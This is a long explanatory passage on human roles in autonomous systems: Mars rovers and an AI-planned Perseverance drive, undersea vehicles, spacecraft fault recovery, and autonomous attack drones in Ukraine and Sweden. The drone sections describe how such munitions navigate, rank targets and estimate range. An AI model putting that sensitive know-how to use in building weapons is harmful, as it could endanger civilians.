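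Rover planners, or drivers, write the part of the plan that moves the rover. Inverse describes one of them, Vandi Verma, working a ten-hour shift on Martian time and wearing 3D glasses to see the ground from the rover's viewpoint. Planners set the waypoints and mark "keep-out zones" that the rover must not enter. A mistake can end a mission. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got free.

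### Steering around hazards

The rovers first took over some of the steering. In 1997 Sojourner assessed the ground ahead using 20 measurement points. Perseverance uses 600,000, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). Its AutoNav software turns pairs of pictures into a three-dimensional map of hazards and picks a path between the planners' waypoints while the rover is driving. Spirit and Opportunity used the first Martian version of AutoNav for about 5% of the distance they drove, while Perseverance has used AutoNav for more than 90% of its distance.

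The 90% overstates how often Perseverance chooses its own path. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, count all driving in which the software maps the terrain, even if the rover then ignores the map and follows the planners' path. Their breakdown runs to September 2024:

| What the rover did | Share of distance |
|---|---|
| Mapped the ground and steered around hazards | 75% |
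| Mapped the ground but followed the planners' path | 15% |
| Followed the planners' path without mapping | 9% |
| Followed the planners' path but would stop at a hazard | 1% |

The rover found its own way for three-quarters of the distance, a very large change from Spirit and Opportunity. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share was still 75% in December 2025.

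Speed helps to explain the change. According to ScienceAlert, Opportunity and Curiosity had to stop, take pictures and process them before choosing a path, so letting them steer used up driving time. Perseverance has a second computer for processing images. It has averaged 93 metres an hour when steering around hazards and 82 when following a path set by the planners, though the planners may have chosen the path themselves on harder ground. Verma and colleagues write that the team often chooses autonomous driving because it is about as fast. This fits the stopgap view, since the planners let the rover do most of the steering once it could steer well without losing time.

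Human planners still had to take over at times. For two months in the spring of 2024, they guided Perseverance by hand because AutoNav could find no acceptable way through steep, rocky ground. This was partly because engineers had forbidden AutoNav to climb slopes of more than 16 degrees, based on how a test version of Curiosity had performed in pure sand. Engineers later raised the limit after simulations showed that this was safe, and they also improved the software. By the end of 2024, Perseverance had driven itself up slopes of more than 20 degrees. Some of the manual driving was therefore what Bradshaw and colleagues call under-reliance. People also had the new job of working out how much freedom the software should have.

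Late in 2024 the rover crossed a 75-metre stretch so featureless that its software could not track its own movement. The stretch caused 42% of all such failures in the mission up to December 2025. After two drives stopped early, planners switched off the usual protection and told the rover to carry on as long as it could measure its movement once every 20 metres. The ground had proved firm, and they knew from the rover's design that it could free itself even if its wheels had spun for that distance. Their decision to break the usual rule drew on knowledge that the navigation software lacked.

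The rover has since begun to take over another task, working out its own position. In February 2026, after a 159-metre drive, it did this by matching its pictures to a map made from orbit. A rover that can correct its position this way could drive a kilometre or more on a single plan, so planners would need to step in less often.

### Choosing what to study

Software has a much smaller part in choosing what the rovers study. Since 2016, a program called AEGIS has picked some targets for Curiosity's laser instrument by searching images for rocks that fit the scientists' criteria. According to NASA JPL, Verma hopes AI will also search huge numbers of rover images and flag interesting features for the science team. In both cases, people decide what counts as interesting.

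Two attempts to grind the surface off a rock in 2025 show how a rover team weighs scientific interest against risk. In March the scientists wanted to study a rock named Great Mountain, although it was more uneven than the drilling guidelines allowed. The team accepted the risk, but the drill slipped and the rover failed to expose a fresh patch. In July the scientists pressed for a rock so small that the engineers expected it to turn under the drill. The rock moved and the rover stopped early, but it had already ground deep enough for the scientists to study the patch. Recovering from a slip often takes a sol (a Martian day) or more. Software could estimate the chance of a slip, but someone has to decide whether studying the rock is worth the days that might be lost.

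That year the scientists also asked for a way to empty a sample tube, so that they could discard a rock core if they later found a better one. The rover had eight tubes left, and they could not say in advance what the better rock would be.

Chan and colleagues found the same thing in daily planning. Scientists start with a rough idea and learn what they want by comparing possible plans and talking to one another. The interviews suggest that people can't realistically state their intentions fully beforehand, although much research on autonomous planning assumes they can. This is a good argument against giving a rover a fixed list of goals and leaving it alone, but a weaker one against using an AI that can join the conversation and ask what the scientists mean. Such an AI was much harder to build in 2021 than it is in 2026. Chan and colleagues themselves want software that helps people work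 out their intentions gradually.

### Scheduling the day

The On Board Planner took over Perseverance's scheduling on 5 October 2023. Until then, people on Earth had to schedule extra time in case a drive or an arm movement took longer than expected, so the rover waited whenever it finished early.

Chien and colleagues report that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly. Science productivity rose by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). The mission used the saved time and energy for more driving and sampling, as the law of stretched systems predicts.

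The productivity figure measures what the rover achieves but not how many hours people spend planning, which could have gone up. Chan and colleagues warned that operators who delegate decisions to a spacecraft would have to think through several ways the day might go, since they would no longer know exactly what state it would be in. They also expected missions to need specialists to explain the software to the scientists.

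### The drives of 8 and 10 December 2025

AutoNav steers between waypoints but cannot plan far ahead, because it works only from images from the rover's cameras. People therefore continued to choose the waypoints. In December 2025, JPL tested whether Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, could choose them instead.

JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving the rover. Claude then analysed orbital images of Mars and data on the slope of the ground, and identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It built a route from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It also wrote the commands in a programming language that JPL had developed for earlier rovers.

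The engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover, which they use every day to predict where the rover will go and what hazards it will meet. The check covered more than 500,000 variables. The rover drivers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. They divided the route more finely where it passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, because pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly.

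Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. The second drive took two and a half hours. Claude set the waypoints, but AutoNav still chose the path between them. According to JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, the drivers use an animation of the paths the rover had considered to understand why it took one over another.

People chose where the rover should go, supplied background knowledge, checked the planned route, changed it and sent it. NASA JPL's description of the route as planned "without the input of human route planners" is true only of the first draft.

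The correction at the ripples is modest evidence for keeping a human reviewer, because the drivers had better pictures than Claude at that point and JPL could give Claude those pictures next time. The evidence would have been stronger if Claude had missed the ripples in the same pictures. Two drives are also too few to show how often a reviewer would catch a serious mistake.

The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time they spend planning routes. This forecast comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude. Anthropic expects the operators to use the saved time for more drives and analysis, so the mission may not need fewer people even if the forecast is right.

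AI route planning does not seem to have become routine by the autumn of 2026. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) still described it in August as something NASA was testing. In October, JPL wrote that rover planners on Earth select the waypoints.

### Longer drives and a smaller team

On 11 October 2026 Perseverance broke Opportunity's record for the longest distance driven on another world, reaching 45.22 kilometres to Opportunity's 45.16. Opportunity took 5,111 sols to cover its distance, an average of 9 metres a sol, while Perseverance took 2,006 sols and averaged 23. Better navigation software accounts for much of the difference, although the rovers also crossed different terrain and stopped for different reasons.

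Perseverance set the record for the longest drive in a single sol on 19 June 2025, when it covered 411.7 metres and steered itself for 403 of them. According to Maimone and colleagues, human planners helped to make the drive that long. The planners had the rover set off as soon as its motors were warm enough, and used the slope of the ground to work out how late it could keep going before the low sun shone into its cameras. Opportunity's drivers had less reason to plan in such detail, because a rover that has to stop to work out its path cannot go nearly as far in a day. With Perseverance, the planners' attention had moved from individual rocks to the whole day's drive.

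Staff numbers are harder to compare because JPL created Perseverance's robotic operations team for this mission, and earlier missions had no exact equivalent. The team has had up to 60 engineers, who look after the arm and the drill as well as the driving. Its jobs have also changed. In January 2025, after the rover's small helicopter had stopped flying, JPL disbanded the group that worked with it and, a month later, set up a group of three to build shared software tools.

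Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 people left the team, 53% of its members according to Maimone and colleagues. That implies the team started with about 47 members. JPL replaced only 40% of those who left, so the team would have had about 32 members at the end. In the same period, the rover climbed out of its crater and set its single-sol record.

The departures had causes other than automation. Nine people lost their jobs to layoffs or budget cuts, and four left because JPL changed its policy on working from home. The others moved to another employer, another job at JPL or further study. The rover's autonomy may have helped the remaining engineers to cope. But the staff shortage slowed the growth of that autonomy by delaying tests of new driving software, and JPL kept some of the new features switched off until the team could test them.

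### What space professionals would delegate

For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five people from different space companies in November 2023. Most were managers or executives with an engineering background, and one had been a spacecraft operator.

They were willing to let machines make decisions that cannot wait for a signal from Earth, control large fleets, and make fine corrections to a spacecraft's course. Some trusted the machine more than the operator in an emergency. One did not want people "grabbing the stick" and burning all the propellant. They still expected people to set the goals, check what a machine reported, and take over after unexpected failures.

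Several of the interviewees' reasons for keeping people had little to do with who performs better. One company let people abort its spacecraft's operations to win trust, although an abort at the wrong moment could increase the danger. Another interviewee had given astronauts tasks mainly so they would feel involved. Cost was also a reason, since developing autonomy for a single mission could mean "spending $100 to save a nickel". A company that reused the software many times, however, might save money in the long run.

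Five interviews are too few to show how common these views are. Managers may mistake an operator's well-founded worries for resistance to change. The mission operators Chan and colleagues interviewed put more weight on coordination. Seven of the ten had jobs that involved it, and some of these jobs appeared only months after operations began, once the need became clear. The people in these jobs passed news between teams, explained scientists' aims to engineers and proposed compromises, none of which the rover's driving software does.

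### Trust or purpose?

People may still check the rover's work because their trust has lagged behind what the machine can do. The 16-degree limit is good evidence for this, since engineers later found they could safely relax it. But caution was reasonable before the tests, given how serious a mistake could be. For the same reason, several of the people Smith and colleagues interviewed planned to start new missions with less autonomy and add more as they gathered data.

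If this is the whole explanation, we would expect engineers to check less as successful drives accumulate. That has already happened with steering. Perseverance has driven as far as 700 metres without a person reviewing its progress, and nobody insists on approving each turn. The same may happen with route planning. Engineers could at first review every route an AI draws, then only those that cross difficult ground, and eventually leave the check to the virtual replica.

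The other explanation is that people remain because choosing what to explore is the purpose of the mission. This is a reason to keep the scientists, who are like the engineer inspecting a bridge through a drone's camera, but not the drivers. Engineers who check a route for sand protect the mission, and a machine that did this better could replace them without changing the mission's purpose.

Most scientists would probably delegate more to software if it found rocks that taught them more than the ones they chose themselves. But someone would still have to decide what they were trying to learn. Scientists who study the geology and atmosphere of Mars already have to negotiate for the rover's time with colleagues looking for traces of ancient life, and a better rover would not settle which group's question matters more.

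## What happens when the operator cannot reach the vehicle

Perseverance's drivers can normally reach it every day, but the operators of a robot submarine or a jammed drone may be unable to reach it between launch and the end of its task. The stopgap view should be strongest in such cases, unless people can do their part of the work earlier or later, or find another way to get a message through.

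### Why radio fails in seawater

Salt makes seawater a good conductor of electricity. A radio wave passing through it sets up electric currents, which turn the wave's energy into heat. The wave's strength falls to 37% of what it was over a distance of roughly

250 / √*f* metres,

where *f* is the frequency in hertz. For an AM radio station broadcasting at a million hertz, that distance is 25 centimetres. Ten metres down, the strength has fallen by the same proportion 40 times, and nothing useful is left. Lower frequencies reach deeper, but they carry very little data and need enormous aerials. Satellite navigation signals fade within centimetres, so a submerged vehicle cannot use them to find its position.

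Sound travels much further than radio through seawater. It moves at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message reaches a vehicle 3 kilometres away in 2 seconds. The bigger problem than this delay, which is tiny compared with the one to Mars, is how little data sound can carry. Water absorbs high-pitched sound, so only lower pitches work over long distances, and echoes from the surface and the seabed blur the signal. Over a few kilometres, an acoustic modem typically sends between a few hundred and several thousand bits a second. At 5,000 bits a second, a one-megabyte sonar image takes almost 27 minutes to send.

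An operator on a nearby ship can follow a vehicle's position, depth and battery level. The operator can also tell it to surface or head for a new waypoint, but can't steer it by watching its camera. Blue-green light carries far more data than sound, but usually only over tens of metres.

### A survey dive

Suppose a company wants to map the seabed along the route of a new cable. It uses an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), a robot that swims with no cable to the surface. Before the dive, the team considers currents, fishing nets, steep ground and shipping, and decides whether the map is worth the chance of losing the vehicle. It then programs a route of parallel lines, spaced so that the strips of seabed covered by the sonar overlap. At 2 metres a second, with strips 200 metres wide, the AUV can map up to 1.4 square kilometres an hour. Flying lower gives sharper images but narrower strips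 and a greater risk of collision.

The team also writes rules for emergencies. If water leaks in or the battery runs low, for example, the AUV may drop a weight and float to the surface.

During the dive, the AUV estimates its position from its acceleration and its speed over the ground. Small errors build up, to perhaps 10 metres after 10 kilometres with good equipment. A ship can follow and send corrections by sound, or the AUV can surface for a satellite fix. Otherwise, the operator has little to do except read short status messages, which stop if the ship leaves to do other work.

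After recovery, technicians recharge the vehicle and download its data. Surveyors correct the track, look for gaps and decide what the images show. If the AUV passed an unexpected wreck in the second hour of a 20-hour dive, they learn of it 18 hours later, and a closer look requires another dive. Programming the AUV to go back and photograph any object above a certain size can reduce this problem. But programmers have to choose the size beforehand, and the AUV will use battery power photographing every boulder above that size.

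### Losses under ice

Floating up is a good emergency rule for an underwater vehicle in open water, but under an ice shelf it traps the vehicle against ice that may be hundreds of metres thick. In February 2005, British scientists lost the autonomous underwater vehicle Autosub2 under the Fimbul ice shelf in Antarctica. An inquiry could not establish exactly what had gone wrong, partly because the evidence was still under the ice.

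Before its successor, Autosub3, went under Pine Island Glacier, the researchers Mario Brito, Gwyn Griffiths and Peter Challenor asked eight experts to judge how likely each of 63 faults and incidents from the vehicle's history was to cause a loss. The researchers turned these judgments into a curve showing the vehicle's chance of surviving a mission of a given length. An owner can use such a curve to decide how much risk to accept. For example, if each mission carries a 3% chance of loss, six missions carry about a 17% chance of losing the vehicle. Autosub3 completed six missions under the glacier in early 2009.

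Such planning reduces the risk but does not remove it. In January 2024, the University of Gothenburg's AUV Ran failed to return from a dive under another Antarctic ice shelf, the Dotson, which it had partly mapped two years earlier.

Other explorers responded to a loss by restoring the link between operator and vehicle. In 2019 an expedition lost an AUV under the sea ice of the Weddell Sea while searching for *Endurance*, Ernest Shackleton's ship, which sank there in 1915. The expedition that returned in 2022 brought vehicles that could follow a programmed route while trailing a fibre-optic cable, so people on the surface could see sonar images as they arrived. They found the wreck about 3,000 metres down. Ice and weather also differed between the two years, so this does not prove that the cable was responsible for the find. But it let the searchers examine a promising shape at once instead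 of waiting for a vehicle to return with its data.

### Vehicles that keep a pilot

Most vehicles with a cable are remotely operated vehicles (ROVs), such as Mindell's Jason. The cable carries commands down and live video up, and usually power as well. A pilot can therefore use the ROV's mechanical arms to turn a valve or collect a sample. But the ROV has to drag the cable and stay close to its ship.

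Companies often use AUVs to search a large area and an ROV to look closely at what the AUVs find. In November 2018 the survey company Ocean Infinity used this combination to find the *San Juan*, an Argentine submarine that had disappeared a year earlier. Its AUVs scanned the seabed with sonar, and people on the ship picked out suspicious shapes in the images and confirmed the wreck with an ROV's camera.

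An ROV's pilot doesn't have to be at sea. The survey company Fugro has a 12-metre uncrewed boat, the *Blue Essence*, that carries an ROV and relays its pictures by satellite to a control centre on land. Ocean Infinity runs survey ships with a reduced crew aboard and some of the usual shipboard staff at a centre in Southampton. The pilots and surveyors in these centres do much the same work as before, but they can switch between vessels without travelling, so a company may need fewer of them for each ship. These savings come from a better communications link and have little to do with the vehicle's autonomy.

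### Hunting for mines

A navy can send an AUV into a minefield instead of a crewed ship. The AUV scans the seabed with sonar, and analysts later mark objects in the images that might be mines. A diver or a vehicle with a camera then inspects each object, and people decide whether to destroy it.

Software can do some of the marking, but harmless objects greatly outnumber mines. Suppose an area contains 5 mines and 10,000 rocks, oil drums and lost anchors. Software that detects every mine and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects would produce 200 false alarms. Inspecting them at half an hour each would take 100 hours. An analyst who could rule out 150 of them from the images, without also dismissing a mine, would save 75 hours.

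Better software would leave the analyst less to do, as the stopgap view predicts. A commander would still have to decide how small the remaining danger must be before ships may use the channel. Leaving the human work until after the dive does little harm here because most mines stay where they are. The AUV does not have to act on what it finds, and the analysts can take their time.

Keeping an operator in contact with the vehicle becomes harder as naval missions get longer. The US Navy's Orca, a robot submarine about 26 metres long, is meant to travel thousands of kilometres and lay mines. In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office found the programme at least three years late and 64% over its original cost estimate, and Boeing delivered the first test vehicle in December 2023. Australia signed a A$1.7 billion contract in September 2025 for a fleet of large robot submarines called Ghost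 Sharks.

An uncrewed submarine can still receive orders if it comes up and raises an aerial. In 2025, operators in Australia controlled the Royal Navy's 12-metre *Excalibur* while it was in British waters. But an aerial above the surface can reveal the submarine's position, so a commander who wants it to stay hidden has to rely on a plan that may be weeks old.

### How jamming cuts the pilot's link

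In the air, the enemy disrupts communication by jamming. The most common attack drones in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. A jammer floods the drone's radio frequencies with noise so that the drone cannot pick out the pilot's commands. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so the signal from a jammer 200 metres from the drone is 2,500 times as strong as the signal from an equally powerful transmitter 10 kilometres away. Hills and buildings also start to block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose control just before the drone reaches its target.

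One answer is to connect the vehicle to its operator by cable, as on the *Endurance* expedition. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that drones trailing a fibre-optic cable now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. There is no radio signal to jam, so the pilot keeps control to the end of the flight. This is substantial evidence that lost links do not inevitably lead to autonomy. However, the drone has to carry the whole cable, which limits its range, and the cable can snag or break.

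The alternative is to let the drone finish the attack alone. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) describes software that locks onto the image of a target in the drone's camera and keeps the drone flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. A pilot with the call sign Mex described a strike 20 kilometres away on what looked like a Russian tank and said, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

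This guidance covers the final several hundred metres, according to United24 Media. A drone flying at 25 metres a second crosses 500 metres in 20 seconds, so the pilot has seen the target very recently. Russia has similar weapons. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that Russian developers say their Tyuvik drone attacks by itself after an operator has determined the target.

### From a chosen target to a chosen area

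Longer-range drones leave more of the choice to software. Ukraine's "middle strike" drones attack supply routes, depots and command posts up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) gives the defence ministry's account of how they work. Before launch, planning software chooses a route that avoids known air defences and jammers. An operator flies the drone to a designated square on the map, where its onboard computer takes over.

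The munition's computer finds its position by comparing roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite images. It searches the camera image for the types of military equipment it is trained to recognise and locks onto one, and the munition dives at it. As with other loitering munitions, people choose the area, the types of target and the moment of launch, but not necessarily the individual target.

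Ukraine says that a human must make any decision to strike. A pilot clearly makes that decision when locking an FPV drone onto a tank. When a drone finds a truck by itself, a human has made the decision only if sending the drone to that area counts as making it. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* observes that such systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. Some of the middle-strike drones come close once they reach the target area.

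The boundary is also unclear for FPV drones. Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that the software recognises cars and motorcycles, so a pilot can mark a point 2 or 3 kilometres from a car and the drone will adjust its aim to the car.

### How common it is, and how well it works

Pavlov and Hunder reported in November 2025 that Ukraine had introduced dozens of these guidance systems, some of them in thousands of drones. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates their large-scale use to 2025 for FPV drones and 2026 for middle-strike drones. One middle-strike drone, the Hornet, has a range of more than 200 kilometres. A defence source quoted by Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, said Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September 2026, or over 100 a day, and that most of those strikes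 used AI guidance and targeting.

Much less is known about how often guided drones hit. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official said that most FPV units hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time, and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10%, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The official blamed the misses mainly on jamming and predicted a hit rate of about 80% for drones run by AI. Raising a unit's hit rate from 10% to 80% would cut the average number of drones it uses per hit from ten to 1.25, saving pilots as well as drones.

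The 80% figure was a forecast, and nobody seems to have published a measured rate for 2026. A guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, which costs about $50, supposedly raises the success rate up to fourfold. Since no rate can exceed 100%, a fourfold increase is possible only for units that had been hitting a quarter of the time or less, and the gain for a skilled pilot must be smaller.

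A drone pilot called Bohdan, whose unit tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that the software was "still raw, unfinished tech" and performed poorly against vehicles moving over uneven ground, though it may have improved since then. Russian crews have painted zebra stripes on their vehicles to confuse the image recognition. The Ukrainian ministry says its software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, but each side can keep adapting to the other.

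Operators also seem to keep control where a miss would matter most. A Russian security source quoted by Rozouvan said that most of the Ukrainian drones striking Russia flew pre-programmed routes, while some sent against high-value targets were still under active control. The source is an adversary with an incomplete view of Ukrainian operations, but the pattern is plausible because a commander can accept some misses among thousands of cheap drones sent to attack trucks, but may want a person to guide the one sent to a command post.

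Mistakes can also kill people who were never targets. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the remains of this and other drones believe Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). The evidence comes from one side in the war. Even if the investigators are right, the drone may have chosen the station correctly by its own criteria and failed to reach it.

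### The Swedish test

In January 2026 a drone at a test range in Sweden found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped explosives. It was an ALMA, a cheap attack drone that BAE Systems is developing with software from the Swedish company Scaleout. People had defined the mission and set its limits, and one of them pressed a button to start it. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), a pilot stood by but never took over. Amir (2026) points out in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person.

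Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how this kind of software works. It describes a different aircraft and different targets, so it may concern another flight in the same series of tests. The drone recognises a vehicle in its camera picture and estimates the distance from how large the vehicle appears. If *F* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *L* the vehicle's real length and *l* its length in the picture, also in pixels, then for a vehicle seen from the side

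distance = *F* × *L* / *l*.

If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a 7-metre vehicle that spans 35 pixels is 200 metres away. A half-size decoy would look twice as far away as it was. The drone averages many such estimates, giving more weight to those with higher confidence, and Scaleout reports errors of 1 or 2 metres.

It then scores each object by its type, how often the drone has seen it and how sure the identification is. The drone pursues the highest-scoring object. If that vehicle disappears behind trees, the drone flies to where it last saw it and keeps looking. People can set the criteria for each mission, which lets them decide beforehand whether a radar matters more than a command vehicle.

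The ALMA test shows that a small aircraft can carry out the whole sequence using its own computer. It is weaker evidence of what happens when an operator cannot intervene, because the link to the drone stayed up throughout. The test also took place on a controlled range with a few vehicles to choose from. Weapons could already choose their own targets. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radars whose positions were unknown at launch. However, a radar reveals its position by transmitting, while a weapon using a camera has to distinguish an army vehicle from anything that resembles one.

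People also update such software between flights. Scaleout's chief executive says new sensor data can adapt a model trained in the desert to a city within a day (24 Канал, *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами*, 2026). If so, the team can respond to a new camouflage pattern by the next day's flight, but not in time for the drone that first encounters it.

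### Why the US has been slower

The US military uses weapons like the Hornet less, though not for lack of invention, since the Hornet's manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, is American. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, finds that drone autonomy still requires "significant pilot involvement". Steckler blames entrenched habits, slow political and bureaucratic processes, and a weakened industrial base. To build autonomous drones in very large numbers, American factories would need substitutes for Chinese parts, and some substitutes do not exist yet.

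American trials are still small. *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* (Prus, 2026) describes a January 2026 test at a Florida range in which, according to the drone company Auterion, one operator used three autonomous drones to destroy three targets at once.

Steckler thinks a major war would remove most of the barriers but not all, since new doctrine, training and supply chains take time. This fits what happened in Ukraine, where jamming made pilots urgently want a system they might otherwise have considered unfinished. Steckler still wants the Pentagon to keep and modernise its testing, because troops will use autonomous weapons widely only if they trust them. Institutions and trust, as well as capability, therefore help explain why pilots remain involved.

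### Decisions made in advance

Because of lost links, no one steers the vehicle during many dives or the last seconds of many attacks. People still choose which seabed to survey or which area to attack, but they cannot change those decisions when something new turns up.

How much losing contact with a vehicle matters depends on how quickly the situation changes and whether anyone can undo the result. A wreck that an autonomous underwater vehicle passes one day will still be there the next. A bus that enters a target area after a weapon is launched may leave or be destroyed before anyone knows it was there. A first-person-view (FPV) drone hits its target 20 seconds after the pilot locks on, so there is little time for something unexpected to enter the area. There is more time for this when a drone searches an area for its own target.

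Planners can limit the danger by choosing a smaller area, setting a shorter time limit or programming the drone to abort if it cannot identify a target with enough confidence. They can also add conditions, such as never attacking near a civilian vehicle, but these work only if the drone's software can reliably recognise one. The person who draws the boundary can decide beforehand what the drone may attack inside it, but without a link cannot call off the attack if a family drives in.

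## Who deals with failures nobody foresaw

Mission planners can prepare only for the problems they think of, and the argument that machines need human partners rests largely on the problems they miss. If Woods is right that a machine cannot detect when its model of the world has stopped matching the world, someone outside the machine has to notice and work out what to do. Spacecraft and disaster robots are a good test of this, because they often go to unexplored places and their engineers have published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

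### The stall on Deep Space 1

In May 1999 NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent run a working spacecraft, Deep Space 1. Operators gave it goals instead of a list of timed commands. One part of the program turned the goals into a plan, another carried it out, and a third, called Livingstone, compared the spacecraft's readings with a model of its hardware to work out what had failed. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how the team tested Remote Agent with simulated failures. For example, when a camera switch appeared to be stuck on, Remote Agent made a new plan that left the camera running.

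A real fault appeared within a day. At about 7 a.m. on 18 May, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine when it should have. They used low-level commands to get more information from the program, stopped the experiment, and found the cause by late afternoon.

Two processes in the software were sending each other signals. One would check for a new signal and, if none had arrived, pause until the next one. This time a signal arrived between the check and the pause. The first process missed it and paused, while the second waited for a reply, so neither could restart the other. This had not happened in more than 300 hours of ground testing.

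Livingstone could not have found the fault, because it modeled the spacecraft's switches and valves but not Remote Agent's own code. The engineers could read the code, and they knew when the engine should have stopped. But in NASA JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, Nicola Muscettola, one of the program's developers, credits it with "providing a list of possible reasons for the bug".

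The engineers wrote a correction, but the mission's managers refused to send it because nobody had tested it enough. They judged that the stall was unlikely to recur and instead approved a new six-hour plan that the team had designed and tested overnight. During that run, supporting software failed to confirm that the engine had changed state. Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine start-up and still met the rest of its objectives.

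The stall was partly foreseen. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that two years earlier they had found an error of exactly the same form in another part of the program. They used a model checker, a tool that tries every possible order of events in a simplified version of a program. The developers wrote the code responsible for the stall after that check, and nobody repeated the check on the new code. Preparing the simplified version of one part had taken about 12 person-weeks.

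After the flight, the same researchers tested whether their method would have caught the fault. Some of them read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, partly because they remembered the earlier error. Others, who had no hint of where the fault was, modelled those lines, and the model checker found the fault within the weekend. Software could therefore have caught this failure before launch if someone had chosen the right code for it to check.

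Ordinary testing had also depended on what people expected. The planner's tests were based on the spacecraft taking at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. The developers discovered this shortly before the flight and redesigned the experiment to avoid situations where the planner might run out of time.

### The lost chip on Voyager 1

Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, stopped sending readable data on 14 November 2023. It was 24 billion kilometres away, so a command took 22½ hours to arrive and the reply took just as long. Roeder (2024) reports in *Termination Shock* that the mission had about a dozen staff, many of them part-time, and no flight-software engineers. JPL recruited a special team from its other projects and its retired engineers.

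The team suspected the computer that packages data for transmission, but the fault had also disabled the normal way of reading its memory. They eventually bypassed the software and changed values in the memory directly, which their predecessors had been afraid to do. What came back looked like gibberish, but someone noticed that the value "333B" appeared many times. Engineers had filled the computer's backup memory with the value 3333 before abandoning it in 1981. One bit in each word of that memory is stuck, so every 3333 reads as 333B. The repeated value meant that the gibberish had to be a copy of the computer's memory.

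The team compared it with a copy saved before the failure and found 256 corrupted words, about 3% of the total and the amount a single chip holds. No free space was large enough for the lost code. According to NASA (2024), the engineers split the code into sections, fitted them into gaps elsewhere, and corrected every reference to the old locations. They sent the first part on 18 April 2024, and two days later they could read the spacecraft's engineering data again.

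Unlike the spacecraft, the engineers had a saved copy of the memory and a record of what their predecessors had done in 1981. But much of this knowledge was new to them, and they had to find instructions in handwritten notes and work from hand-drawn circuit diagrams. Scientific American's *Voyager 1's Immortal Interstellar Requiem* reports that they could see how earlier teams had solved a problem but not always why they had chosen that solution. Bob Rasmussen, an engineer who had joined the project in 1975, came out of retirement to help.

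Unsurprisingly, people with modern computers could do more than a 1970s computer with 16 kilobytes of memory. Much of what they needed was on paper, and an AI that could read the whole archive might have found it sooner. But the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, told Roeder that "you can't capture everything that you've learnt" in writing. That is a reason to involve Rasmussen as well as consult the archive, and to worry about missions that outlive their engineers.

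### Ninety minutes to repair a Moon lander

Intuitive Machines had much less time in February 2024. Hours before its lander Odysseus was due to touch down on the Moon, controllers found that the laser rangefinders that measure its height would not turn on. Engineers had forgotten to unlock a safety switch before launch, and it could only be unlocked by hand. Mike Hansen, the company's head of navigation systems, told Reuters (2024) that the checks that would have revealed this were slow and costly, and that the company had knowingly taken the risk.

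Odysseus happened to carry a NASA experiment, the Navigation Doppler Lidar, which also measures height and speed with lasers. According to NASA's *Flight Opportunities Community of Practice Webinar* (2024), the company's contract did not allow it to rely on the experiment for anything critical, so it asked for permission. Controllers kept the lander in orbit for one more lap, which gave them an hour and a half to finish and send software that would use the experiment's measurements.

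The repair did not work. The navigation system was still reading status signals from the disabled rangefinders and ignored the lidar's data throughout the descent. New Atlas reports that the engineers had missed a data flag that would have let the software check whether the measurements were valid. Odysseus came down using its cameras and motion sensors, landed about 2.5 kilometres short of its target and tipped over.

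The lidar itself had worked. Karlgaard, Lugo and colleagues found in *Navigation Doppler Lidar Performance Assessment and Trajectory Reconstruction* that all three of its beams measured the ground continuously for more than five minutes. On the evening of the landing, CNN called the lidar the instrument that saved the mission. Only later did the company learn from the lander's data that the software had never used it. The lander had reached the surface using its remaining automatic navigation.

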